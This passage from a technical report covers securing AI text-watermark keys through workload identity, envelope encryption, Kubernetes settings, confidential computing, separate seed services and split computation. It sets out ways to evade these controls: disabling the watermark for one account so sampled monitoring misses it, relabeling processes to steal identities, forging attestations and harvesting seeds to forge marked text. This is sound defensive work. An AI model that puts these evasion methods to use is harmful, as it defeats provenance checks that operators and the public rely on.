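Altered code can behave correctly when it recognizes a test. Fixed contexts and prompts are easy to recognize, so the operator should vary them. Live samples are harder to anticipate if the gateway picks them at random after the server has finished writing. If the server picks the samples instead, altered code can submit only watermarked answers.

Random sampling still won't find a small, targeted loss. Suppose a saboteur turns off the watermark for one account that receives one in 10,000 answers. A monitor that samples 1,000 answers a day would check about one of that account's answers every ten days, and its missing watermark would be lost among some 500 ordinary misses. Neither test would reliably catch SeedHijack either, because an attacker can steer a few words and leave the watermark valid.

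Canary sampling also needs a detector that holds the key, so running a separate monitor in every data center would create more places where the key could be stolen. A provider that already runs a central detection service can send the samples there without adding another copy of the key. The samples are customers' conversations, though, so the provider has to protect them in transit and delete them after the check.

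## How should the key reach the generating program?

An operator can keep the watermark key encrypted in storage and have the inference server fetch and decrypt it at startup. The server then has to prove its identity without a password stored on the machine, since that password would be another secret to steal. The usual systems for this were developed for passwords and certificates, and their documentation doesn't mention watermark keys, so applying that documentation to watermark keys is an inference.

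One delivery runs as follows:

1. Before the server starts, the operator encrypts the watermark configuration with a data key, has a key management service (KMS) encrypt the data key, and stores both results.
2. An agent program on the machine proves the machine's identity to a central identity server.
3. The inference server asks the agent for an identity of its own. The agent checks what the program is and gives it a certificate that expires after an hour.
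4. The inference server uses this identity to log in to the KMS, which decrypts the data key and returns it.
5. The inference server decrypts the configuration with the data key, then discards the data key.
6. It passes the watermark key to the logits processor without writing it to a disk or an environment variable.

In vLLM, the logits processor's startup code is a good place to carry out steps 3 to 6, because the key then never appears in the start command or in the settings that `/server_info` returns.

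### How the server proves what it is

If a program logs in to a secret store with a password, someone first has to deliver that password to the program safely. Engineers call this the secret zero problem. Workload identity avoids it by identifying the program from facts that the machine or the cloud provider can confirm.

SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is a widely used program that implements it. A SPIRE deployment has a central server, which signs identities, and an agent on every machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two rounds of checks, one for the machine and one for the program.

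The check on the machine is called node attestation. On an Amazon cloud machine, the agent fetches an identity document that AWS issues for that machine and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server checks with AWS that the document is valid and can look up further details, such as the machine's tags. If everything matches, the agent receives its own certificate. On an operator's own hardware, the agent can instead use a private key held in a security chip, or a join token, which is a code that works once. A join token is weaker evidence because someone has to deliver it, which makes it a small secret zero.

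The check on the program is called workload attestation. An administrator registers the inference server with a list of selectors, which are properties the program must have. When the inference server starts, it contacts the agent over a connection local to the machine, without sending a password. The agent uses the operating system to identify the calling process, then looks up details such as its user account and container. If the process has all the registered properties, the agent gives it a certificate and the matching private key.

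How much the identity proves depends on the selectors. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called Pods and divides a cluster of machines into named areas called namespaces. In an example from Unit 42, the registration accepts any Pod that runs in a certain namespace under a certain service account, which is an account for programs. Anyone who can start a Pod there under that account can obtain the identity. An operator can add the container image's hash as a selector to exclude tampered images, but this doesn't exclude an approved image that contains a malicious package.

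By default, a SPIRE certificate lasts one hour and a token in the alternative JWT format lasts five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The agent renews certificates automatically. Short lifetimes protect a watermark key less well than they protect a database. A thief with a stolen certificate can read the database for an hour at most, but can fetch the watermark key in one request and keep using it after the certificate expires.

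Attackers can also target the SPIRE server. SPIFFE (2020) scored possible attacks on SPIRE, and the four highest-scoring attacks all involved a compromised server stealing or misrepresenting identities. Moving the signing key into better-protected hardware wouldn't prevent these attacks, because an attacker who controls the server can still make it sign anything. The SPIRE server's administrators are therefore among the people who could obtain the watermark key.

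A cloud KMS doesn't accept SPIRE certificates until the operator configures which signatures it should trust. SPIRE can publish the necessary public keys to IAM Roles Anywhere, an AWS service that exchanges certificates for temporary AWS credentials.

### Cloud versions of workload identity

Cloud providers offer similar systems for programs that run on their own platforms. In EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, an operator links a service account to a role. According to AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works*, when a Pod with such an account starts, the cluster gives it a token valid for 24 hours and the address of an agent on the same machine. The agent obtains temporary credentials for the role, and AWS's software library inside the container collects them.

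The library looks for credentials in several places in a fixed order and uses the first valid ones it finds. If an old access key is stored somewhere the library checks before the new role, the program keeps using the old key. AWS presents this as a safe way to migrate, since the operator can set up the new role before removing the old key. But an operator who forgets to remove it still has a long-lived key that malware can steal, even though the new system appears to be in place.

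Another weak point is the metadata service, a local address where a cloud machine can request credentials for its own role. AWS (2025) warns that unless the operator restricts access to this service, containers can use the machine's role and may be able to obtain the roles of other Pods. The malware in LiteLLM's October release requested such credentials. Because Pods that share the machine's network settings can always reach the metadata service, the machine's role should not have permission to decrypt the watermark configuration.

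Google's version, Workload Identity Federation for GKE, lets an operator grant permissions to groups as large as all Pods in a cluster, according to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*. If access to the watermark key were granted that broadly, a logging tool running in the cluster could fetch the key.

### Envelope encryption

Once the server has an identity, it can request the watermark key. Envelope encryption protects the stored configuration with two keys. A data key encrypts the configuration, and a master key encrypts the data key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* stresses that the master key never leaves the KMS.

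To prepare the configuration, the operator's software generates a random data key, encrypts the configuration with it and sends the key to the KMS, which returns an encrypted copy. The software stores this copy next to the encrypted configuration and deletes the unencrypted data key. A thief who copies the storage can't read the configuration or the data key without the KMS.

A watermark configuration is small enough that the operator could encrypt it directly with the KMS, without a data key. Google Cloud's KMS accepts up to 64 kibibytes directly, and a SynthID-Text key can be 240 bytes. Direct encryption is simpler, but the watermark key then passes through the KMS unencrypted every time a server starts. With envelope encryption, the KMS handles only the data key, so someone who could observe its traffic would also need the encrypted configuration to recover the watermark key. The data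 key can also encrypt larger related files, such as a trained detector.

Encryption also helps against tampering if the operator limits who can encrypt. Google Cloud recommends AES-GCM, which lets a server detect and reject an altered configuration. An attacker could still replace the whole package with one containing their own watermark key, but only if they could get the KMS to encrypt a new data key. Inference servers only decrypt, so their role doesn't need permission to encrypt. Someone with access to the storage could also put back an old package, such as one whose key has leaked. The server can guard against that by checking the key's label against the one it expects.

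### What changing each key does

Operators often rotate the master key on a schedule, but this doesn't renew the secrets that the key protects. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* explains that the KMS creates new key material, by default once a year if the operator has turned on automatic rotation, and uses it for new requests. The KMS keeps the old material so that it can still decrypt existing data keys, and nothing in the operator's storage changes.

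| Key replaced | What happens | What it helps against | Watermark on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key | The KMS uses new material for future encryption and keeps the old | Overuse of one master key, which AWS considers very unlikely | Same as before |
| Data key | Software decrypts the configuration and encrypts it again with a new data key | A thief who has the old data key but no copy of the encrypted configuration | Same as before |
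| Watermark key | Every server and the detector load new random numbers | Forging and precise removal on text written after the change | New |

If a thief copies both the encrypted configuration and the plain data key, the watermark key inside stays useful to the thief until the operator replaces it. Rotating the master key doesn't help, because the thief can decrypt the copied configuration without it. AWS says that this rotation "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key." Switching to a new data key doesn't help either, because the old one still decrypts the thief's copy.

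Some systems can also re-encrypt existing secrets during a key rotation. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Secrets*, an administrator of the NeMo Platform, NVIDIA's software for running AI models, can do this for all stored secrets. The old encryption key can then be removed, but the secrets themselves don't change.

In an emergency, an operator might disable the master key to cut off access to the watermark key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that this doesn't affect data keys until a program next calls the KMS. A running inference server has already decrypted its configuration, so it will keep marking text with the old key. A replica launched afterward can't get the key, so the operator should make sure it exits at startup instead of producing unmarked text.

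### What Kubernetes does by default

Many operators will store the key in a Kubernetes Secret, the built-in object for passwords, keys and other small pieces of sensitive data. The default settings protect this data less than the name suggests.

Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted in etcd, the cluster's database, unless an administrator turns encryption on. The values look scrambled because Kubernetes writes them in base64, but anyone can convert base64 back to the original without a key. Kubernetes' *Secrets* and its companion guide on good practices list who can read one:

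- Anyone with access to etcd can read every Secret.
- Anyone whose permissions for the cluster's API cover a Secret can read it, and permission to list Secrets also reveals their contents.
- Anyone who can create a Pod in a namespace can read every Secret there, by starting a Pod that uses it.
- Any privileged container can read all the Secrets in use on its machine.

An ordinary container can read only the Secrets its own Pod requests. Kubernetes also sends a Secret only to machines running a Pod that needs it.

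Encrypting etcd protects the Secret if someone steals the database or a backup. It doesn't stop someone who uses the API or creates a Pod, because Kubernetes decrypts the Secret for them. The disk encryption that some cloud providers apply by default has the same limit.

The operator can close part of this gap by encrypting the configuration with a data key before storing it in a Secret. Someone who reads the Secret then gets only encrypted data and still needs KMS permission to decrypt it. But a person who can create Pods in the inference server's namespace may be able to start one under the server's service account, which would give it the server's identity and therefore that permission. Selecting by image hash makes this harder, but the person could still run the approved image with a different startup command. The inference server should therefore have its own namespace, where few people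 can create Pods.

Two Kubernetes settings can also cause the server to leave text unmarked or mark it with an old key. If a developer marks a Secret as optional and it is missing, Kubernetes starts the Pod anyway, and a server that doesn't check for the key would then write unmarked text. Kubernetes normally updates mounted Secrets when they change, but not those mounted through the subPath feature, so a replica that uses subPath could keep an old watermark key after the others have changed. Even an updated file has no effect if the logits processor reads it only at startup, so the operator should restart every replica after a key change.

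### Keeping the key in memory only

Encrypting the key in storage does little good if the decrypted key then ends up in a file. A container image is the worst place for it. Images consist of layers, and a file added in one layer remains there even if a developer deletes it in the next. Anyone who can download the image can recover the key, and old images often stay in a registry for years.

Environment variables keep the key out of the image, but every program the server starts inherits them by default. The Ollama flaw exposed environment variables, and the malicious `torchtriton` and LiteLLM packages collected them.

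A memory-backed volume is better than an environment variable. Kubernetes can present a Secret to a container as a file held in the machine's memory, and it deletes its local copy when the Pod is gone. Child processes don't inherit the file's contents automatically, and an error report is less likely to include them. However, any code that can read the container's files can read this one while the Pod runs, and a flaw that lets outsiders request arbitrary files from the server would expose it.

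The file can also reach a disk through swap. By default, the Kubernetes agent on a Linux machine won't start if swap is on. Administrators can change this, but Pods still get no swap unless another setting allows it. Kubernetes' *Swap memory management* explains that memory-backed volumes avoid swap with the `noswap` option, which Linux officially supports from version 6.3 and some distributions have added to older versions. On a machine without it, Kubernetes logs a warning and carries on, so the operator has to check the log.

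Fetching the configuration directly from the KMS and the operator's storage avoids creating a file with the plain key. The encrypted configuration can be in an ordinary file, since it is useless without the data key. The plain key then exists only in the process's memory, which the developer can protect further.

Locking memory pages keeps them out of swap. A page is usually 4 kilobytes, so a SynthID-Text key easily fits in one. Debian's *mlock.2*, a Linux manual page, warns that a computer entering suspend mode copies even locked memory to disk. Servers rarely suspend, but saving the full state of a virtual machine can also write locked memory to disk. An older Debian edition of the manual page adds that a child process doesn't inherit its parent's locks, so each worker process has to lock its own copy of the key.

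Developers can also exclude pages from crash dumps. The option, described in Linux man-pages' *madvise(2)*, overrides the system's general dump settings. Another option fills chosen pages with zeros in any child process that starts as a copy of its parent. The manual recommends it for cryptographic secrets and PRNG seeds, and a watermark key is much like both. But a worker that expects to inherit the key from its parent may read zeros and use them as its key, and the detector would then find no watermark in its text. A known-answer test in each worker at startup would reveal the mistake.

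These options cover only the pages the developer chooses, not the extra copies that Python makes or any copy in GPU memory. A developer can reduce the number of copies by writing a small module in C, which gives direct control over memory. The module decrypts the configuration into a locked page, computes the seeds there and passes only the seeds to the rest of the program. It can also overwrite the data key immediately after use.

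### What each control stops

The table shows how well each of the three controls protects against each route by which a watermark key can leak. "Stops" means the attacker can no longer get the key by that route if the operator has set up the control correctly. "Slows" means the attacker needs more access, more time or better code. "Open" means the control makes no real difference.

| Route | Workload identity | Envelope encryption | Memory-only injection |
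|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk or image | Slows: the disk has no long-lived login for the KMS | Stops | Stops, if swap and crash dumps are covered |
| Leaked log | Slows: a login found in a log soon expires | Open: the server logs the decrypted key | Slows: the key isn't in settings or environment variables that the server prints |
| Debug endpoint | Open | Open | Slows: `/server_info` doesn't return the key, but `/collective_rpc` can still reach it |
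| Memory over-read | Open | Open | Slows: there are fewer copies to find |
| Bad package in the server | Open: the package can use the server's identity | Open: the package can ask the KMS too | Slows: code that collects only files and environment variables misses the key |
| Privileged container | Open | Open | Open |
| Insider | Slows: no shared password, and each request leaves a record | Slows: storage administrators see only encrypted data | Slows: staff who can view deployment settings don't see the key |

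Envelope encryption protects the key only against theft of stored data. It is still worthwhile because old disks, backups and images are hard to track, and a watermark key in a forgotten backup could remain in use for years. Memory-only injection affects more of the routes by which the key can leak, but rarely closes one completely.

Workload identity also separates programs on the same machine, a benefit the table doesn't show. If LiteLLM's October malware had run in a gateway container beside the inference server, it could have used the gateway's identity, but that identity would have no right to the watermark key. This separation works only if the operator has also restricted the metadata service.

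All three controls protect the key only until the server decrypts it. After that, any code in the same process can read it.

### An attacker with root on the machine

An attacker who has root on the machine may also be able to impersonate the inference server. Unit 42 demonstrated this kind of attack on SPIRE. The SPIRE agent determines which container a process belongs to from its control group, a label Linux uses to manage processes together. Root can change these labels. The researchers gave their own process another container's label, and the agent issued them that container's identity. They also built a tool for defenders that repeats this attack for every program on a machine. Unit 42 had not seen attackers use the technique.

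Selecting by image hash would probably not have stopped it. The agent uses the label to find the matching container in Kubernetes' records and reads the hash from there, without examining the calling program's files, so it would have found the hash of the genuine image.

An attacker with root access can already read the inference server's memory, so requesting the key from the KMS doesn't expose a key that was safe before. But it is easier than searching gigabytes of memory for an unmarked number, and the KMS log would show what looks like an ordinary startup. The attacker may also be able to use the server's identity to read configurations that the server hasn't loaded, such as the one containing next month's key.

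Unit 42 advises operators to assume that root on a machine gives access to every identity assigned to it. Operators can limit the damage by assigning fewer identities to each machine. The SPIRE server sends each agent only the registrations meant for its machine, so an operator can register the inference server's identity for the inference machines alone. Root on another machine, such as one that runs overnight reports, then doesn't help an attacker get the watermark key. Operators should also keep privileged containers and unrelated programs off the inference machines. AWS likewise warns that Pod Identity doesn't make containers a security boundary. Hardware attestation can remove the need to trust the machine's administrator, but it has drawbacks.

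### Who may read or change the key

Nobody needs to see the watermark key in normal operation, so the access rules can be strict. One group can manage the KMS and another can deploy the inference server, and neither should be able to do the other's job. Packt's *Cloud KMS best practices* recommends keeping the KMS in a separate cloud project from the programs that use it. EKS Pod Identity supports this division of duties because administrators link roles to service accounts in one system and set the roles' permissions in another. Someone who controls only the Kubernetes side can't give a role new permissions.

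The right to change a key needs the same protection as the right to read it. On the NeMo Platform, workspace administrators can update or delete a secret, but only platform administrators can read its value. This works well for an API key, but if the detector reads the watermark key from the same entry, a workspace administrator could replace it with a key of their own and forge watermarked text.

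The operator can require two people to approve the few cases in which a person has to read or replace the key, such as a move to another KMS. The inference server's own requests can't wait for approval, because replicas start automatically when traffic rises. A single insider could therefore avoid approval by making their request look like the server's. To prevent this, two people should also approve changes to KMS permissions and SPIRE registrations, and any new Pod in the inference server's namespace. The approvals have to come from separate devices or accounts that one attacker can't easily control together. LiteLLM's October release didn't meet this condition.

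Audit logs show whether people follow these rules. AWS CloudTrail records requests for credentials and keys, but SPIRE's audit log is off by default. The Kubernetes documentation suggests an alert when one user reads several Secrets at the same time. Watermark keys allow a more precise check, because a server should request its data key only when it starts. If 20 replicas each restart once a week and make one request per restart, the log should show 20 requests a week. Any extra request without a matching startup needs an explanation. The people whose actions the log records shouldn't be able to edit it. The log can't show reads from the server's memory.

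Finally, each model should have its own watermark key, as Hugging Face recommends, and its own identity, with permission to decrypt only that model's key. If one master key encrypts the data keys for ten models and every server can use it, an attacker who takes over one server and can reach the storage can decrypt all ten configurations, even though each model has a separate watermark key. A separate master key for each model, usable only by that model's servers, limits the attacker to one watermark.

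## Can the key be kept out of the generating program?

An operator can keep the watermark key out of the generating program by moving it to a separate service, or by splitting it among several machines so that no single machine has the whole key. The operator can also leave the key in the program and encrypt the program's memory so that the machine's administrator can't read it. Cloud providers already sell machines with encrypted memory. The separate-service option is inferred from how watermarks work, and the split computation is a research prototype that was timed on GPT-2.

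### Encrypting the whole server's memory

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that keeps a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's administrator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM, while Intel's SGX protects a single program. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the GPU by encrypting data that travels between the GPU and the main processor. On servers with several GPUs, it can also encrypt the links between them.

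The KMS releases the key only after attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of what software is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out this process for model weights, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, describe the checks on the GPU. Applied to a watermark key, the steps would be:

1. When the confidential VM starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads.
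2. The VM sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. A verifier checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates, and that the report matches NVIDIA's reference values.
3. The VM creates a temporary key pair. It sends the public half to the KMS in a document that the hardware has signed and that contains the software hashes.
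4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the images the operator has approved.
5. The KMS encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and returns it. The host passes the message along but can't read it, because the private half never leaves the VM.
6. The server decrypts the watermark configuration and gives the key to the logits processor.

An attacker with root on the host can fool a SPIRE agent by relabeling a process, but this doesn't change the hashes the hardware signs.

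By default, a Kubernetes administrator can use the cluster's normal tools to open a shell inside a confidential VM. Schambach and colleagues therefore add a check on the program. A module in the VM's operating system hashes the program, and a key-release service sends secrets only to a program with the right hash. The module also turns off memory dumps. A server needs attestation only at startup. In 100 runs, attesting the VM and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and checking the program added about 0.015 seconds. Attestation would probably take longer in production, because the verifier in these tests ran on the same machine and skipped some checks that it couldn't yet perform on the test hardware.

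An attacker could also get the key through the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit its release policy can give themselves permission to decrypt. The operator also has to withdraw permission from old images. Otherwise, an attacker could start an old image with a known flaw, let it pass attestation, and break into it once it has the key.

### How much encrypted memory slows the server

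Published measurements of how much confidential computing slows inference vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, using an H100 on Google Cloud. Those figures divide the difference by the slower speed; dividing by the faster speed gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. Wang, Waqas and Smith suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

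Schambach and colleagues reported a speed difference of 35% to 63% on an H200, with the largest gaps when the server handled few requests at once. The time between tokens rose by a similar 35% to 74%, so they probably also divided the difference by the slower speed. In that case, the loss relative to the faster speed was about 26% to 39%.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a performance loss of 1% to 3% on B200 GPUs after tuning, but 30% to 40% with unmodified software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, but their explanation of the gap may also account for some of the disagreement among the other tests. Encryption slows communication but hardly affects the GPU's calculations. Each instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test that sent about 181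 instructions per token, encryption made each token take 2.41 times as long. Recording all the instructions in advance and sending them as one package reduced the factor to 1.04.

A watermark can add to this overhead. If each of SynthID-Text's 30 reweighting passes needed a separate instruction, they would add 0.36 milliseconds per token (30 × 12 microseconds), about 2% of the 15.6 milliseconds that Gemma 7B took in Google DeepMind's test. Running the whole watermark as a single GPU program, as Ceppi and Sanchez do for the green list, would avoid most of this added time.

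### What can still read the key inside

Encrypted memory stops the host's administrator and privileged containers from reading the key, but all code inside the server can still read it. If an operator had built one of the malicious LiteLLM releases into an approved image, attestation would have confirmed that the machine was running that image, with the malware in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this reason, and advise removing every package the server doesn't need.

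Attestation at launch also doesn't cover files that the program reads later. If the operator keeps vLLM's cache or the script for a custom logits processor in a directory on the host, the host's administrator can edit those files and run code inside the protected VM. The approved image must include these files, or the server must check their hashes before using them.

Encrypted memory doesn't prevent the server from leaking the key. An over-read like the one in Ollama would still work, because the processor decrypts memory for the program that owns it. The server could also write the key to a log.

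### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections cheaply. Their attack, Battering RAM, uses a small circuit board that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The board sits between the processor and its memory and is harmless until the attacker flips a switch. It then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works against Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4, an older type of memory.

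*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the newer DDR5 memory that uses a device built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. The device only observes encrypted data, but the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. By matching repeated patterns, the researchers extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its attestations. They could then sign false attestations for programs running without any protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. In a separate test, they extracted a private key from a running SGX program without forging an attestation.

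The processor makers don't plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigations.

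For a provider with guarded data centers, direct extraction is mainly an insider risk. The attacker must install the device and, for TEE.fail, also change the server's operating system. A random watermark key may be hard to read this way, because the method works best on data with few possible values. A provider whose model runs on a partner's hardware must also trust the partner's staff.

Forged attestation is a more serious threat because the attacker can do the physical work at home. They could buy a server, extract its attestation key and use it to request the watermark key from the provider's KMS. This would work if the attacker could reach the KMS and the KMS accepted any genuine Intel machine running the approved image. The operator can prevent this by accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, one of the defenses Chuang and colleagues recommend.

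Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious host exploits flaws in how AMD processors route memory during startup. The host can then read and change the memory of a confidential VM and forge its attestation reports. Encrypted memory therefore keeps out the host's administrator only if the processor has no such flaw.

Major cloud providers offer confidential VMs or similar protected environments, but their suitability for protecting a watermark key is inferred from their use for other secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes technology that the company is "researching and building" to protect model weights and users' data. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) decrypts watermark keys inside a TEE, but those watermarks are in the model itself and show whether a device is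 running an approved model.

### A separate watermark service

An operator can protect the key from bad packages by keeping it out of the inference server. A green-list watermark needs the key for only one small step, hashing it with the preceding tokens to get a seed. A separate service could hold the key, receive the preceding tokens and return the seed. The inference server would then compute the green list and sample as usual. The figures below are calculations, not measurements of a running service.

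The amount of data depends on what the service returns. SynthID-Text with 30 layers gives each token 30 bits, so a full table for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes 3.84 million bits, or 480 kilobytes. The service could instead return the bits for the 100 most likely tokens, or only a seed.

| What the service returns | Data per generated token | One stream at 64 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
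| 30 bits for each of 128,000 tokens | 480 kilobytes | 31 megabytes per second |
| 30 bits for each of 100 candidates | 375 bytes | 24 kilobytes per second |
| One 64-bit seed | 8 bytes | 512 bytes per second |

A server handling 100 streams would receive about 3 gigabytes per second if sent full tables, but about 51 kilobytes per second if sent seeds.

Seeds also cause less delay, because the server can request the next seed as soon as it has chosen a token and receive it while the model computes the next scores. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond and the model needs 15, the server doesn't have to wait. A request about 100 candidates can't start until the model has produced its scores, so it adds the full millisecond, or about 6% at Gemma 7B's speed.

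An operator would have to adapt existing code to use such a service. For example, the public version of SynthID Text uses a separate secret integer for each of its 30 layers. Either the service would have to return 30 values per step, or the operator would have to change both the server and the detector to derive all 30 layers from one seed.

### What the seeds reveal

A compromised server can save every seed it receives. Each seed reveals the green list for one context, so the risk depends on how many contexts there are. If the green list depends on one preceding token, 128,000 seeds reveal the whole watermark. Those seeds take up about a megabyte, and an intruder making 1,000 requests a second could collect them in just over two minutes. Unigram uses the same green list everywhere, so a single seed would reveal it.

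With four preceding tokens, there are about 2.7 × 10²⁰ possible contexts. Even at a million requests a second, collecting all the seeds would take more than eight million years. An intruder could still collect seeds for common phrases, which would help them forge parts of later texts.

The service must also compute the seed with a cryptographic function that nobody can reverse. If the service multiplied the key by the previous token's number, the server could recover the key by dividing the seed by that number.

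A hardware security module signs data without releasing its key, but an intruder who controls the computer can still make it sign anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make a similar point about a KMS, where security comes to depend on who has permission to use the key rather than who knows it.

A compromised inference server could also request seeds for text that the model never wrote. A 200-token forgery needs about 200 seeds, so an intruder making 1,000 requests a second could mark 18,000 such passages in an hour. The intruder can't get new seeds once the provider cuts off access, but with a stolen key they could keep forging for as long as the detector accepted that key.

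The service can also limit and record seed requests. If a server generated 10 million tokens in a day but requested 15 million seeds, the operator should find out why. Speculative decoding complicates this check, because the server needs seeds for draft tokens that it later rejects. An intruder could also stay within the normal total by leaving customers' answers unmarked and using the seeds requested for those answers to forge watermarked text.

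The service can be a small program with few packages and no GPU, so it is much easier to check than an inference server. The operator could run it in a TEE on a separate machine, which would also protect the key from that machine's administrator. It would be cheaper to run the service as a separate process on the inference server's machine. That would protect the key from an over-read and, if the process has its own user account and Python installation, from an ordinary malicious package. It wouldn't protect the key from anyone with root access.

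The service also has to protect customers' text, which it could reconstruct from the overlapping pieces of an answer in successive requests. If the service fails, the inference server has to stop answering or send unmarked text.

### Splitting the key among several machines

A separate service still leaves one program with the whole key. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting several machines calculate a result together without any of them seeing the secret. Fargues, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *PrivMark*, apply it to watermarking with three machines. The method writes each secret number x as

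x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does. With a limit of 100, for example, the shares 17, 58 and 67 add up to 142, which wraps around to 42. Each machine gets two of the three shares. The machine with 17 and 58 learns nothing about the secret, because the missing share could be any number, but any two machines together could recover it. The machines can add secret numbers on their own, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

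PrivMark builds on PostMark, a method that marks text after the model has finished writing it and doesn't use a green list. PostMark's secret is a table that links words to randomly assigned lists of numbers. A program converts the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then selects the words whose lists are closest to it. A second language model rewrites the text to include those words. Even without PrivMark, the generating program doesn't need the secret table, but the marking program does.

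Fargues and colleagues wanted to protect the language model and the user's data as well as the watermark, for example when several companies share a model without showing each other the model or their data. PrivMark therefore splits the model's weights, the user's data and the watermark table, and runs the rewriting model itself under multi-party computation. The researchers timed this with GPT-2 on a 50-token input, without GPUs.

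| Step | No protection | Three parties on one machine | Local network | Wide-area network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting the text into numbers | 1.2 s | 24 s | 38 s | 393 s |
| Comparing and ranking words | 0.04 s | 0.06 s | 0.07 s | 2.8 s |
| Rewriting the text | 58 s | 1,267 s | 1,551 s | Over an hour |
| Detecting the watermark | 1.2 s | 172 s | 322 s | 4,037 s |

Rewriting on a local network took about 27 times as long as it did without protection, and the parties exchanged about 71 gigabytes of data. This is far too slow for a chatbot. In a later version of the paper, Fargues and colleagues leave modern large models to future work.

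But nearly all of the overhead comes from protecting the language models. Comparing and ranking the words, the steps that use the secret table, took less than a tenth of a second on the local network. A provider that wanted to protect only the watermark key could split just the keyed step across machines. For a green list, though, the machines would have to run that step together for every token. If the hash took ten rounds of messages at 1.5 milliseconds each, it would add 15 milliseconds per token and roughly halve Gemma 7B's speed, unless the server could do other work in the meantime.

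PrivMark's security guarantee holds only if at most one machine is compromised and that machine still follows the protocol while trying to learn secrets from what it sees. The guarantee doesn't cover a malicious package that changes the calculation. If all three machines installed the same malicious package, the attacker could collect all the shares. The machines therefore need different administrators and, as far as possible, different software.

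The detector also doesn't check that the secret table would have selected the watermark words submitted with a text. It only counts how many of those words appear in the text, so someone could submit any text with a list of words copied from it, and the detector would report a watermark. The list therefore has to come from a trusted source.

### Comparing the designs

The table shows what an attacker could do in each case, assuming the attacker reaches only one of the three machines in the split computation.

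| | Encrypted memory | Separate service | Split computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Cloud products exist; use for watermark keys is an inference | Inference from how the schemes work | Research prototype |
| Administrator of the server | Can't read the key unless the hardware has a flaw | Can't read the key but can request seeds | Sees shares that don't reveal the key |
| Bad package in the server | Can read the key | Can't read the key but can request seeds | Sees shares that don't reveal the key; could disrupt the calculation |
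| Physical access to the server | May be able to extract the key | Can't read the key but may be able to request seeds | Sees shares that don't reveal the key |

The separate service is the most promising of the three options for a provider mainly worried about unsafe packages, because it removes the key from the program with the most third-party code and should slow generation only slightly. Someone still has to build one and measure it under real traffic.

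None of these designs forces the server to use the watermark. A bad package can ignore the seed it receives and return unmarked text, and a program that marks finished text can't mark an answer that never reaches it. If the host's administrator changes the image, the KMS withholds the key, but the altered server can still return unmarked answers.

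## Can detection be separated from generation?

Common text watermarks are symmetric, meaning that detection uses the same key as generation. Even if an operator moves the key out of the inference server, every detector still needs a copy. The operator can keep detection inside one guarded service, or use cryptography to let other people check for the watermark without the key. Both approaches reduce the number of places where the key can leak, but a compromised generating program could still mark text that the model didn't write.

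### What a saved detector contains

Anyone who publishes a SynthID-Text detector in the format that the Transformers documentation assumes also publishes the key. Hugging Face's example loads a trained detector, reads `watermarking_config` from its settings, and uses it to build a logits processor, the same component that marks text during generation. The settings also contain the model's name, which the example uses to load the tokenizer. A forger who downloaded a real provider's detector in this format would have the list of integers that makes up the key, the context length and the tokenizer, which is enough to mark text from another model.

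A developer could easily miss this, because the documentation lists only two parameters for the detector's settings: the number of tournament layers and the assumed share of texts that are watermarked. *Add SynthID (watermerking by Google DeepMind)*, the code change that brought the scheme to Transformers, includes a note that the detector can go into a private repository "for security reasons". A private repository exposes the key to fewer people than a public one, but everyone who can read the repository can still read the key.

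The trained part of the detector doesn't need to contain the key. It is a classifier that takes g-values, the zeros and ones that SynthID-Text gives each token in each layer, and estimates the probability that the text is watermarked. Computing the g-values from the text does require the key. An operator can therefore delete the configuration, which contains the key, from the saved file and have the detector fetch it from the KMS at startup. But the public couldn't use a detector without the configuration, because they couldn't compute the g-values.

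The green-list detector in Transformers has no trained part. Its default key is 15485863, the same public number the generator uses by default. If a developer never changes it, the generator and detector will work together, but the key they share will be publicly known.

### Private, semi-private and public detectors

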